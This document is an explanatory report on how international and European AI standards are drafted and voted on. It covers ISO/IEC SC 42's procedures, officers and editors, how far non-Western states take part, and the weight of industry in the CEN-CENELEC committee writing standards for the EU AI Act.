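# Who Writes AI Safety Standards, and Whether Non-Western States Shape Them

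## How an international standard is written and why states care

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Following one is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator makes it compulsory. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and the way phones connect to networks, and since 2018 an international committee has been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). The drafters come mostly from companies, universities, consultancies and public agencies. Governments care who takes part because some of these standards later gain legal effect in countries that had no role in drafting them. The concern is greatest for non-Western states, meaning those outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Japan and South Korea form a separate group because both have set industrial standards for decades.

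"AI safety standard" is a loose term. Broadly, it covers anything meant to make AI trustworthy, including data quality, robustness, bias, human oversight and the way a company manages its AI projects. Most formal AI standards are of this broad kind. Some set out how an organisation should run its risk processes, some give a method for assessing one system's impact, and others set the competence that auditors need. Narrowly, the term covers severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system. Developers' own policies cover those risks far more than formal standards do. A state could therefore shape many AI standards and still have little effect on the most severe risks.

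### The bodies that write standards

Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are central to formal AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the Bureau of Indian Standards and the American National Standards Institute. Some are government agencies and others are private associations. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards. Each country has one vote and one delegation in the joint committees, under the procedural rules in the latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026).

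The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Where a text has policy or regulatory implications, the states decide. Under the procedure in ITU (2024), at least 70% of the governments that reply to a consultation must approve, and the state delegations at the next meeting must then agree with nobody opposed, so one government can hold up a text. ITU's *Rapporteur/Editor Tutorial* (2011) advised chairs against open votes and shows of hands because they push a state to declare its position before it is ready. For other texts, ITU's *About AAP* describes a quicker route with a "last call" of normally four weeks, in which both states and companies may comment.

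CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. European national bodies vote there, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. Once a European standard passes, the national bodies must publish it at home and withdraw any conflicting national standard. States outside Europe have no vote, but they can influence European standards indirectly because the Vienna Agreement (between ISO and CEN) and the Frankfurt Agreement (between IEC and CENELEC) let the international and European bodies work on the same document. In 2022, SC 42 set up a group to identify European AI committee projects that the two could develop jointly (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

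Countries have no vote in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association in which individual engineers or companies write standards and vote on them. Nor do they vote in 3GPP, the partnership behind the 4G and 5G mobile specifications. Regional telecom standards organisations own 3GPP, and engineers from their member companies do the work. 3GPP shows how far companies can settle a worldwide standard without countries voting.

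### From proposal to publication

At a meeting in Berlin in April 2023, SC 42 agreed to ballot a proposal for guidance on human oversight of AI systems. New proposals of this kind now follow a single procedure, which replaced the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 versions on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). A country can join the committee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute, or as an observing member (O-member), which may attend and comment.

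| Stage and document | Who can change the text | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal: new work item proposal | The proposer | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least five of those in favour (four in committees of 16 P-members or fewer) |
| Preparatory: working draft | Experts in the working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee: committee draft | The working group, answering written comments from P- and O-members | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
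| Enquiry: enquiry draft | The working group, answering comments sent with the ballots | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval: final draft | Nobody, apart from obvious errors | The same double threshold |
| Publication: international standard | Nobody | Publication within six weeks |

A national body, another committee or an outside organisation with formal liaison status can propose new work. The proposer starts with an advantage because it nominates the project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline. The ballot on the proposal lasts twelve weeks, or eight if the chair shortens it. A country that votes no has to give a reason, or its vote does not count.

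Registered experts then turn the outline into a working draft. When they agree on it, it goes out as a committee draft for eight to sixteen weeks, which is the main chance for national bodies to change the substance. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept any. The Directives define consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition is sustained, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair can also skip the committee stage if the working group's experts agree and quality would not suffer.

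The enquiry draft goes to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that never joined the committee, for a twelve-week vote. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Suppose 40 P-members vote, 27 in favour and 13 against. The draft clears the two-thirds mark but fails because the 13 objections are nearly a third of all votes cast. If 12 countries from outside the P-membership also vote in favour, the 13 objections fall to exactly a quarter of 52 votes and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can thus settle a close ballot. They need some expertise to do it by voting no, however, because a negative vote without technical comments is not counted.

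After the enquiry vote, the working group deals with the comments. A draft that has passed and needs no technical change goes straight to publication. Otherwise, it usually returns as a final draft for a six-week yes-or-no vote, and any new technical point has to wait for the next revision.

The process often takes 18 to 36 months, according to the same ITU report. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The four consultations add up to about 38 weeks at their default lengths. On those figures, a draft spends between half and three-quarters of the process outside any ballot or formal comment period, mostly with the working group and the committee's officers.

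### Where countries vote and where experts write

Experts in a working group decide by consensus, without national votes. P-members appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. A P-member may appoint any number of experts unless the committee sets a cap. O-members cannot appoint any. The convenor, who runs the group, is also supposed to set national loyalties aside.

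The groups that write standards can be small. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) lists 47 national bodies, more than 4,500 experts and more than 500 standards in development across all of information technology. That averages roughly nine experts per project, although many people work on several. In a group of that size, two or three well-prepared people who come to every meeting can determine much of the wording.

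Experts also need someone to pay for their time. ITU notes that many delegations from the Global South, along with civil-society groups and small firms, lack the money and time to take part, while the staff of large technology companies have a disproportionate influence on outcomes. A state with a vote but no expert in the group typically first sees the text as a committee draft. Its mirror committee, the national committee that settles the country's position, then has a couple of months to review a document that others may have been debating for a year. The Directives also discourage delegations from raising substantial new objections at meetings, because other countries then cannot consult at home.

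ISO has a partial remedy called twinning, which pairs a national body from a developing country with a more experienced one. ISO/IEC (2024) described the aim as making the developing country's body self-sufficient. The 2026 edition of the Directives drops twinning, which ISO now covers in separate guidance.

Because experts speak for themselves, a country's specialists can also help write a text that its mirror committee then rejects. The number of experts a country has is therefore a poor guide to its official position, and its votes don't reliably show who wrote the text.

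### How a voluntary document gains force

Legislators can write a standard into law by copying its requirements or citing it. In the European Union, a company that follows a cited European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, and the EU's AI Act works the same way. A government can also accept bids only from suppliers that meet a standard. Private customers may want an outside auditor to certify that a company meets a standard before they sign a contract. For AI, the main certifiable standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

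Trade law adds a less visible pressure to follow international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers technical regulations, the compulsory rules that governments set for products. Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, WTO members "shall use" it as a basis for these regulations, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. A regulation that follows an international standard for such an aim is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Voluntary national standards fall under a parallel code of good practice, and governments must ensure that their central standards bodies comply with it (Du, *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*).

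The rule can be enforced. In 2002 Peru won a WTO case against the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, and the European regulation was not based on that standard. As the complainant, Peru had to show that the standard was effective and appropriate. Still, an international standard enabled Peru, a middle-sized exporter, to change the law of a much larger market.

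The agreement probably puts less pressure on states to use international standards for AI, because it covers goods but not services. An AI system built into a car or a medical device is covered, but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. The agreement also does not list the organisations whose standards qualify as international. Instead, a WTO committee has set six principles for developing international standards, including openness, consensus and attention to the needs of developing countries. ISO and IEC present their Directives as the way to safeguard those principles.

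If an international standard resembles what a country's firms already do, those firms need to change little, and other governments have a reason to write similar rules. A country that had no part in writing the standard may have to adapt its industry or be ready to defend its own rules as a justified exception.

### Four tests of influence

A state's influence over a standard is easy to overstate because the most visible signs of influence are also the easiest to acquire. It helps to ask separately whether the state votes, whether its people hold posts, whether its text appears in the published standard, and whether others adopt that standard.

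Any national body can become a P-member by giving notice, and it keeps the status if it votes and stays reasonably active. Abstentions count as participation, so a body with a full voting record may have studied the drafts closely or barely at all. Leadership posts have stricter requirements. A national body that wants to run a committee's secretariat has to show that it can pay for the work, and a convenor needs the committee's approval and has to commit to the role for several years.

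A committee chair or convenor has some control over the agenda, the timing, and the judgement of when the group has reached consensus, but holding the post does not in itself add text to the draft. Committee chairs have no vote and cannot also serve as their country's delegate. If a convenor's compatriots contribute little, people from other countries will write most of the draft, however well the convenor runs the group.

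Text is the hardest of the four to trace because a published standard does not credit its clauses to countries, and working-group drafts circulate only among participants. The better evidence is indirect: who proposed the project, who edited it, and whether an earlier national document contains the same definitions or requirements. A proposal's passing its first ballot is weaker evidence because the working group may have rewritten all of the text afterward.

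ISO and IEC members have the right to republish an international standard as a national one, but unlike members of CEN and CENELEC, they have no duty to do so, even if they voted for it. Companies can ignore it too, and ITU describes the use of formal AI standards as still the exception among firms, which often turn to faster unofficial frameworks. When a state publishes an international standard unchanged as its own, this is evidence that those who wrote it have influence. The state can claim a share of that influence only if its own experts helped write the standard.

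## The ISO/IEC committee on AI: members, officers and drafters

JTC 1 created SC 42 in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, and the founding resolution made Wael William Diab of the United States its chair. Heather Benko of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) became committee manager, the official who runs the secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), ISO's management board reviewed the decision and sent comments. The members responded at their first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, by adding societal concerns to the committee's programme. They also took over JTC 1's existing work on big data. ISO and IEC gave final approval in May.

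Plenary meetings have since taken place in Sunnyvale, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, and six were held online during the pandemic. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027, which would make ten years in the post, and ANSI still provides the secretariat. ANSI also provides the secretariat for JTC 1, the committee above it, so one national body administers both.

### More countries, about the same number of people

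At the end of 2020, ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in SC 42. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating and 26 observing members, and some of the new participating members were former observers. Over the same period its published documents rose from 6 to 40 and its active projects from 22 to 61.

The committee reports more than 800 experts and about 250 people at each plenary, half of them online. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gave the same two figures a year earlier, when the committee had 44 active projects and five or ten fewer member countries (the plan lists 65 in one part and 70 in another). Both figures are round, and the committee may have carried them over without recounting. If they are roughly right, the committee added countries faster than experts, and the average fell from 18 experts per active project to 13 in a year.

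SC 42 also reports that a third of its member countries are developing ones, which would be about 25 of the 75. It reported a third in 2024 too, so about a third of the members that have joined since then seem to be developing countries. The committee does not define "developing", and the term overlaps only partly with "non-Western", since it may exclude Singapore and include some European countries. The committee also does not report how many of these countries are P-members, which matters because observers cannot appoint experts to working groups.

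Developing countries could probably still block an enquiry draft by voting together, provided that each one backed its vote with technical comments. If all 49 P-members voted and nobody else did, 13 negative votes would exceed a quarter of the total and defeat the draft. Developing countries would have 16 votes if they made up a third of the P-members. There is no public evidence that they act together. The committee passed 68 resolutions at its two plenaries in 2024, and no non-Western country objected to any of them. The objections all came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Australia and Japan.

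### Who holds the posts

The 2025 plan lists 19 posts, excluding advisory and temporary groups. Eighteen people hold them, because Aditya Mohan of Ireland holds two. SC 42 has five working groups (WGs) of its own and six active joint working groups (JWGs) with other committees.

| National body | Posts | Which posts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair; committee manager; convenor of WG 2 (data); co-convenor of JWG 7 (financial systems)* |
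| Ireland | 4 | Convenor of WG 1 (foundational standards); convenor and secretary of WG 3 (trustworthiness); co-convenor of JWG 7 |
| Japan | 3 | Convenor and secretary of WG 4 (use cases and applications); convenor in JWG 3 (health) |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Both co-convenors of JWG 2 (testing), one of them* |
| Italy | 1 | Convenor in JWG 4 (functional safety) |
| France | 1 | Co-convenor of JWG 5 (natural language processing) |
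| Switzerland | 1 | Co-convenor of JWG 6 (conformity assessment) |
| Australia | 1 | Co-convenor of JWG 6* |
| China | 1 | Convenor of WG 5 (computational approaches) |
| South Africa | 1 | Co-convenor of JWG 5* |
| India | 0 | None |

*The partner committee, not SC 42, supplies this convenor.

China and South Africa are the only non-Western countries with a post, and the South African convenor represents ISO's committee on language and terminology. China holds the only non-Western post among the 15 that belong to SC 42 itself.

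Which groups a country convenes matters as well as how many. Irish convenors run the group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 and the group on bias, robustness and explainability. The joint groups on functional safety, testing and conformity assessment, which deal with whether an AI system is safe enough and who checks it, have Italian, British, Swiss and Australian convenors. China's group works on performance measurement, training efficiency and lightweight models. It also has a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) on its list for five or more years ahead, but so far that is only an entry in a plan.

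Ireland has as many posts as the United States and fills them with only three people, so a large population is not a requirement. A non-Western state of similar size could in principle do the same if it had three specialists and someone willing to pay for their time over several years.

Vacancies are rare, however, and often go to countries that are already well placed. The members unanimously approved four convenors for 2025–2027 at their October 2024 plenary, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Two were incumbents, from Ireland and the United Kingdom. Japan had convened the applications group since it began and kept the post when its convenor stepped down. The successor, Nobuhiro Hosokawa, had been one of the committee's secretaries. A Canadian had led the foundational group since it began, and that post went to Ireland, which already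 convened the trustworthiness group.

### What each post allows

Besides judging consensus, the chair has some say over planning. Diab designed the template that SC 42's groups now use for their yearly roadmaps, although the groups can add to it. The chair also speaks for the members outside the committee, sometimes on their explicit instructions. In April 2024 a neighbouring committee on software engineering wanted to write its own standard for testing machine-learning systems. SC 42's members told Diab and Benko to inform JTC 1 that they would prefer the project not to go ahead (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The final decision lay with JTC 1, where non-Western states have a reasonable presence. The 25 P-members listed for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo included Brazil, China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Africa (ISO/IEC JTC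 1, 2026).

The committee manager launches ballots, circulates documents and issues calls for experts. Most of this work carries out members' earlier decisions, so the secretariat mainly influences timing and procedure. It also has some effect on how people write standards, because Benko and a group of experienced editors designed the training modules for new editors.

Convenors have more influence over what the committee works on. Almost every new project in the 2024 resolutions came to the plenary as a working group's recommendation, and the convenor judges whether the group has agreed on a recommendation. Convenors also control how much time national bodies get to reply. When a meeting to settle comments leaves an issue undiscussed, the convenor can put it to the national bodies in writing. In Seoul, the members asked for at least four weeks to respond. That is a short time for a mirror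 committee to find a specialist, consult companies and agree on a reply.

A project editor has less formal authority than any of these officers, but maintains the draft, puts the group's decisions into words and usually suggests an answer to each comment before the group discusses it. Other experts can overrule the editor at any point, but many are busy with other drafts, so much of the editor's wording is likely to survive. A state that wants its own approach in a standard probably gains more from an editorship than from a convenorship.

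### Who edits the projects

The resolutions list each project's editors but not its proposer. The proposer normally nominates the editor, so the editor's nationality is a fair but imperfect guide to where a proposal came from.

Few editors of existing projects are non-Western. In October 2024 the members renewed 27 editorships. Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan had four each, South Korea three, and the United States, Canada, India and China two each. Austria, France, Sweden and Australia had one each. The German editors' projects included guidance on assessing an AI system's impact and the requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Both can affect what companies everywhere have to do.

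Across the two 2024 plenaries, the committee named 18 editors or nominees for 17 new or possible projects. Six were from non-Western states (three from India, two from China and one from Uganda), compared with four of the 27 for existing work. Of the other 12, four came from South Korea, two each from Japan and the United States, and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries.

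New projects vary in importance. Uganda's Barbara Ritah Atim edits a collection of use cases in which people and machines work as a team. The collection is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements. Two of the Indian proposals were for technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is not ready for a full standard.

Editing one document can also influence others. Xiaoqi Cao of China edited ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. In Seoul the members changed the scope of their guidance on human oversight, a central question in AI safety, so that it now explicitly extends TS 8200. A Japanese expert edits that guidance. It is unclear how much of TS 8200 came from Chinese experts, since the working group had to agree on all of it.

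Sun Wei of China's market regulator said in November 2026 that the country had led the development of 29 foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC, as 付 (2026) reported in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*. In 2024, China had only two of the 27 renewed editorships and two of the 18 new nominations. The larger number could reflect later projects, work that had already finished, or a broader definition of leading a standard.

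### Objections to Asian proposals

At Versailles the committee considered whether to launch ballots on six new projects. All six nominated editors came from Asian countries.

| Proposed project | Editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Removing identifying details from training data | India | US | Brazil |
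| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK | Australia, Brazil |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Quality of the data that generative AI produces | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

The United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four of the six proposals, and only the Japanese one met no objection. The resolutions give no reasons. At the same meeting, the United Kingdom also opposed extra time for a project with a German editor and another with a Canadian one, and Japan objected to a longer schedule for a report on AI in health that a Japanese expert co-edits. The objections to the proposals may therefore reflect a view among some national bodies that the committee has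 too much work and lets its projects run too long, rather than Western resistance to Asian states. The committee's leaders have acknowledged part of the problem and set up a group on best practice for new proposals.

The objections did not stop any of the six ballots. By September 2025 the committee's new work included the Chinese project on describing models, the Indian one on generative AI's output and the Japanese one on teaming, so the Chinese and Indian projects won their ballots despite American and British opposition at the plenary. The other two Indian proposals and the South Korean template are not in the committee's summary of its new work, but they may still have passed, because a project can change its title and the summary may be incomplete.

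South Korea had a similar experience with guidance on lightweight AI systems, which run on limited computing power. The proposal needed a second ballot, which the United States objected to in April 2024, but by October members were refining the scope of an approved project. A determined proposer can evidently get work started without American or British support. The finished standard may still differ from the original outline, because American and British experts can join the working group and argue over every clause.

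Some project ideas come from outside the national bodies. SC 42 runs AI workshops with ISO and IEC that draw about 800 registrations each, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 credits them with prompting several new projects. Seven people planned the series in 2024, including Diab, Benko and staff from ISO and IEC, so the officers have a say in which speakers the committee hears. The OECD, a liaison organisation, also proposed a project, and Eric Sutherland of the OECD was nominated to edit terminology for AI in healthcare.

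### Whom the drafters work for

SC 42 lists the national body of each officer and the country of each editor, but not their employers. Among the 2024 nominees, only Sutherland's employer is given. Researchers can look up individuals one at a time, but there is no official count of how many experts come from companies, consultancies, governments or universities. Nationality can mislead because a multinational company can have employees in several countries' delegations, and the published lists would show them only as, for example, one Canadian and two Germans.

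The list of member countries is public, but the names of the 800 experts are not. ISO restricts the committee's working documents to account holders, including proposal forms, working drafts, and the tables in which drafters record what they did with each national comment. Outsiders therefore cannot work out whose comments the drafters accept, which would be the most direct evidence of influence over the text. The plenary resolutions are easier to find, partly because the Bureau of Indian Standards has put several sets online.

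The mix of interests on the committee is visible only among its liaison organisations. ISO lists 26 that can follow all of SC 42's work and three that take part in individual working groups. Only eight had liaison status at the end of 2020. The 29 include industry groups such as MedTech Europe and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, as well as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Ten are European institutions or associations, among them the European Commission and the European Parliament. No regional organisation from Asia, Africa or Latin America has liaison status, although non-Western states belong to several of the global bodies on the list, including the ITU and UNESCO.

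### Whether a larger membership spreads the drafting

SC 42's leaders set out in their 2024 plan to bring in a wider range of participants. A year later they reported that this challenge was resolved, partly because more countries had joined and brought "new perspectives and a diversity of new requirements".

The record of new projects gives that claim some support, but the change is concentrated in India and China. They account for all four non-Western editorships that the members renewed in 2024 and five of the six non-Western nominations for new work. The other developing members, probably more than twenty countries, had one editor between them. India and China have large technology industries and standards bodies with large staffs, so their progress is a poor guide to what a typical new member can expect.

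Small delegations also have trouble keeping up. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 schedule for the Versailles week listed sessions of the foundational group on all three days between the opening and closing plenaries. The committee had nine working groups at the time, so sessions must have overlapped, and a country with one or two delegates had to choose which drafts to follow. Between plenaries the groups meet by video call. The committee's leaders have listed "call fatigue" and overlapping meetings among their challenges and have surveyed national bodies about them.

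Through ISO's capacity-building programme, delegates from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) economies joined the Seoul plenary, and a delegate from the Philippines helped draft the resolutions at Versailles. Such visits teach people how the committee works but do not fund the months of calls and redrafting that follow.

A country can be a formal member without taking sides on proposals. Brazil, for example, abstained on all six of the Versailles proposals.

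## The European committee for the AI Act and the weight of industry in it

Non-European states that join SC 42 can vote there, but they have no vote in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. JTC 21's standards will still affect their companies, because anyone who sells a high-risk AI system in the EU has to meet the Act's requirements, and following those standards will usually be the simplest way to do that. Large American companies, and one Chinese company, take part in the committee through the national standards bodies of European countries. The European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, received a complaint about how much influence these companies and their European counterparts have.

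### How the law depends on a committee

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education, the courts or critical infrastructure. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an estimate that 10–15% of AI systems are high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Most providers then assess their own compliance.

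Legislators wrote these duties in general terms. For a company that sells software to rank job applicants, Article 9 requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable", but the Act sets no figure for how much unequal treatment that allows. It also sets no threshold for when training data are representative enough. JTC 21 has to turn such phrases into steps that an engineer can carry out and an inspector can check.

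The EU has divided the work this way for product safety since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and technical detail in European standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission described the sequence in a reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover named articles of the Act.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 write the drafts.
3. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.
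4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the Act had passed. In 2025 it replaced that request with one covering Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, whose subjects include risk management, data, oversight, quality management and conformity assessment. Both requests left out ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, which companies join directly. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the omission to a reported view in the EU that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

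Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the articles the standard covers. The recruitment company can ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its precautions are good enough, and a regulator may disagree. This gives small companies without a legal department a strong incentive to follow the standard, and few large companies will want to give up the presumption either.

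The presumption does not guarantee a fair or safe product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can complete every prescribed step for finding and reducing bias and still cause the harm. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, calls JTC 21's work "procedure- and documentation-oriented". It proposed a benchmarking institute to supply more substantive standards, and urged the Commission to fill gaps with its own rules, known as common specifications. Article 41 allows the Commission to write these. In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

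None of this covers general-purpose models as such, for which the EU uses a separate code of practice.

### One approved standard by mid-2026

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In February of that year about a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, could not serve as the quality-management standard for the Act.

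In October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. On 30 September, their Technical Board had paused new proposals unconnected with the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

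The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved in June 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission still has to assess and cite it before it brings the presumption of conformity. As of February 2026, the Commission had cited no standard for the AI Act.

The delay makes the process less open and hurts companies waiting for guidance. A small group of already active experts can finish a draft faster than a full working group, but this leaves the wording to people whose employers could afford to send them from the start. Newcomers from universities or consumer bodies have little chance of joining at that stage.

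### Two counts of who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one of 143 people. It found most of them by searching LinkedIn for people who described themselves, or were described by others, as members, and a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
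| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these groups | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 78 of the 143, or 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, but most of those companies had only one person each, and even Philips and the testing company DEKRA had only two. Nearly a quarter worked for American corporations. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also took part. Huawei was the only Chinese company represented, with four people, and two more had recently left it for other organisations.

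JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent members a questionnaire on 14 March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in the results. In January 2025, however, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority, while noting that it had no official figures.

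The committee's make-up is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so the gap probably comes from the counting. Neither count is certain to cover everyone. The Commission reported more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who declares membership online. That is doubtful for consultants, who can win clients by advertising their committee work and so have more to gain than civil servants. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many people answered the questionnaire or what share fell into each category, and only registered users can see the full results. A trade-union representative leads the task group that ran the questionnaire, and members who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply.

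Classification could account for the whole difference. Of the 143 people, 36 came from academia, think tanks or civil society. If all 29 people outside the main groups were public officials or independents, the total under the questionnaire's definition would be 65, or 45%. If just seven of the 24 consultants also described themselves as independent, the total would reach 72, just over half. A self-employed consultant could use that description in good faith, even with a technology company as a client.

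A headcount is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards, although such committees can have more than a hundred members on paper. Nobody has published a count of hours, meetings attended or comments accepted, which would do more to settle the argument than a better list of members.

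### From a seat to the wording

Companies join JTC 21's work through national standards bodies, and a company with branches in several countries can join through several of them. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a business-oriented model in which a company pays the membership fee and can then ask to join the national delegation. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Another expert, speaking anonymously, recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager.

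Industry's weight matters most in the national mirror committees. Shrishak would advise a large company to send its best people to Germany and France and repeat the message elsewhere. This would also help at the formal vote, where larger countries' votes count for more. Industry supplies more than half of the members of the French and British AI committees. The French committee includes people from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. Two of the 89 British members come from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry.

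Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position agreed by the national committee, but the head can still influence how strongly the country presses its case. One JTC 21 expert observed that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts everyone else to object.

Consultants are harder to trace because participants at a JTC 21 meeting hear a speaker's name and country but not who pays for the speaker's time. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. Its evidence is limited to interviews, some of them anonymous, which do not show how common the practice is, and the rules would hide it even if it were routine.

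According to Shrishak, a project often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company can submit an existing internal policy and shape the draft before debate starts. The closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. It gives up little by sharing the text, since the CEN-CENELEC copyright policy generally lets contributors keep using what they submit. Shrishak's account is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it, because they would need the original contributions and the successive drafts.

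There is better evidence for the influence of SC 42's texts. A progress chart that Hallensleben published in autumn 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. The chart listed an editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. European consumer groups and trade unions have no automatic right to join SC 42, so they may see a large part of a draft only after others have settled its structure.

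Participants also differ in what they can afford. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills. Natalia Giorgi of the trade-union confederation ETUC said that combining members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to documents. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. On average, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million a year, the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover every field from toys to machinery, not only AI. The Commission's 2025 evaluation concluded that the funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with long projects and with national committees that work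 separately from one another.

Confidentiality rules make industry's weight in the committee harder to check. Under the code of conduct, anyone who uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes needs another participant's consent to reveal that person's identity or affiliation. Working documents should stay within CEN, CENELEC and the bodies that cooperate with them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to widen participation, but it has to refer readers with detailed questions to their national standards body. CEN and CENELEC point out that the newsletter, a public website and a LinkedIn group go beyond what they offer for other standards.

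### The case for industry's part

The European Commission argues that people who build AI systems have to help write the standards for them. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes specialised engineering knowledge, private companies will be the main users of the standards, and a standard protects people only if engineers can apply it. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the expertise the committee needs.

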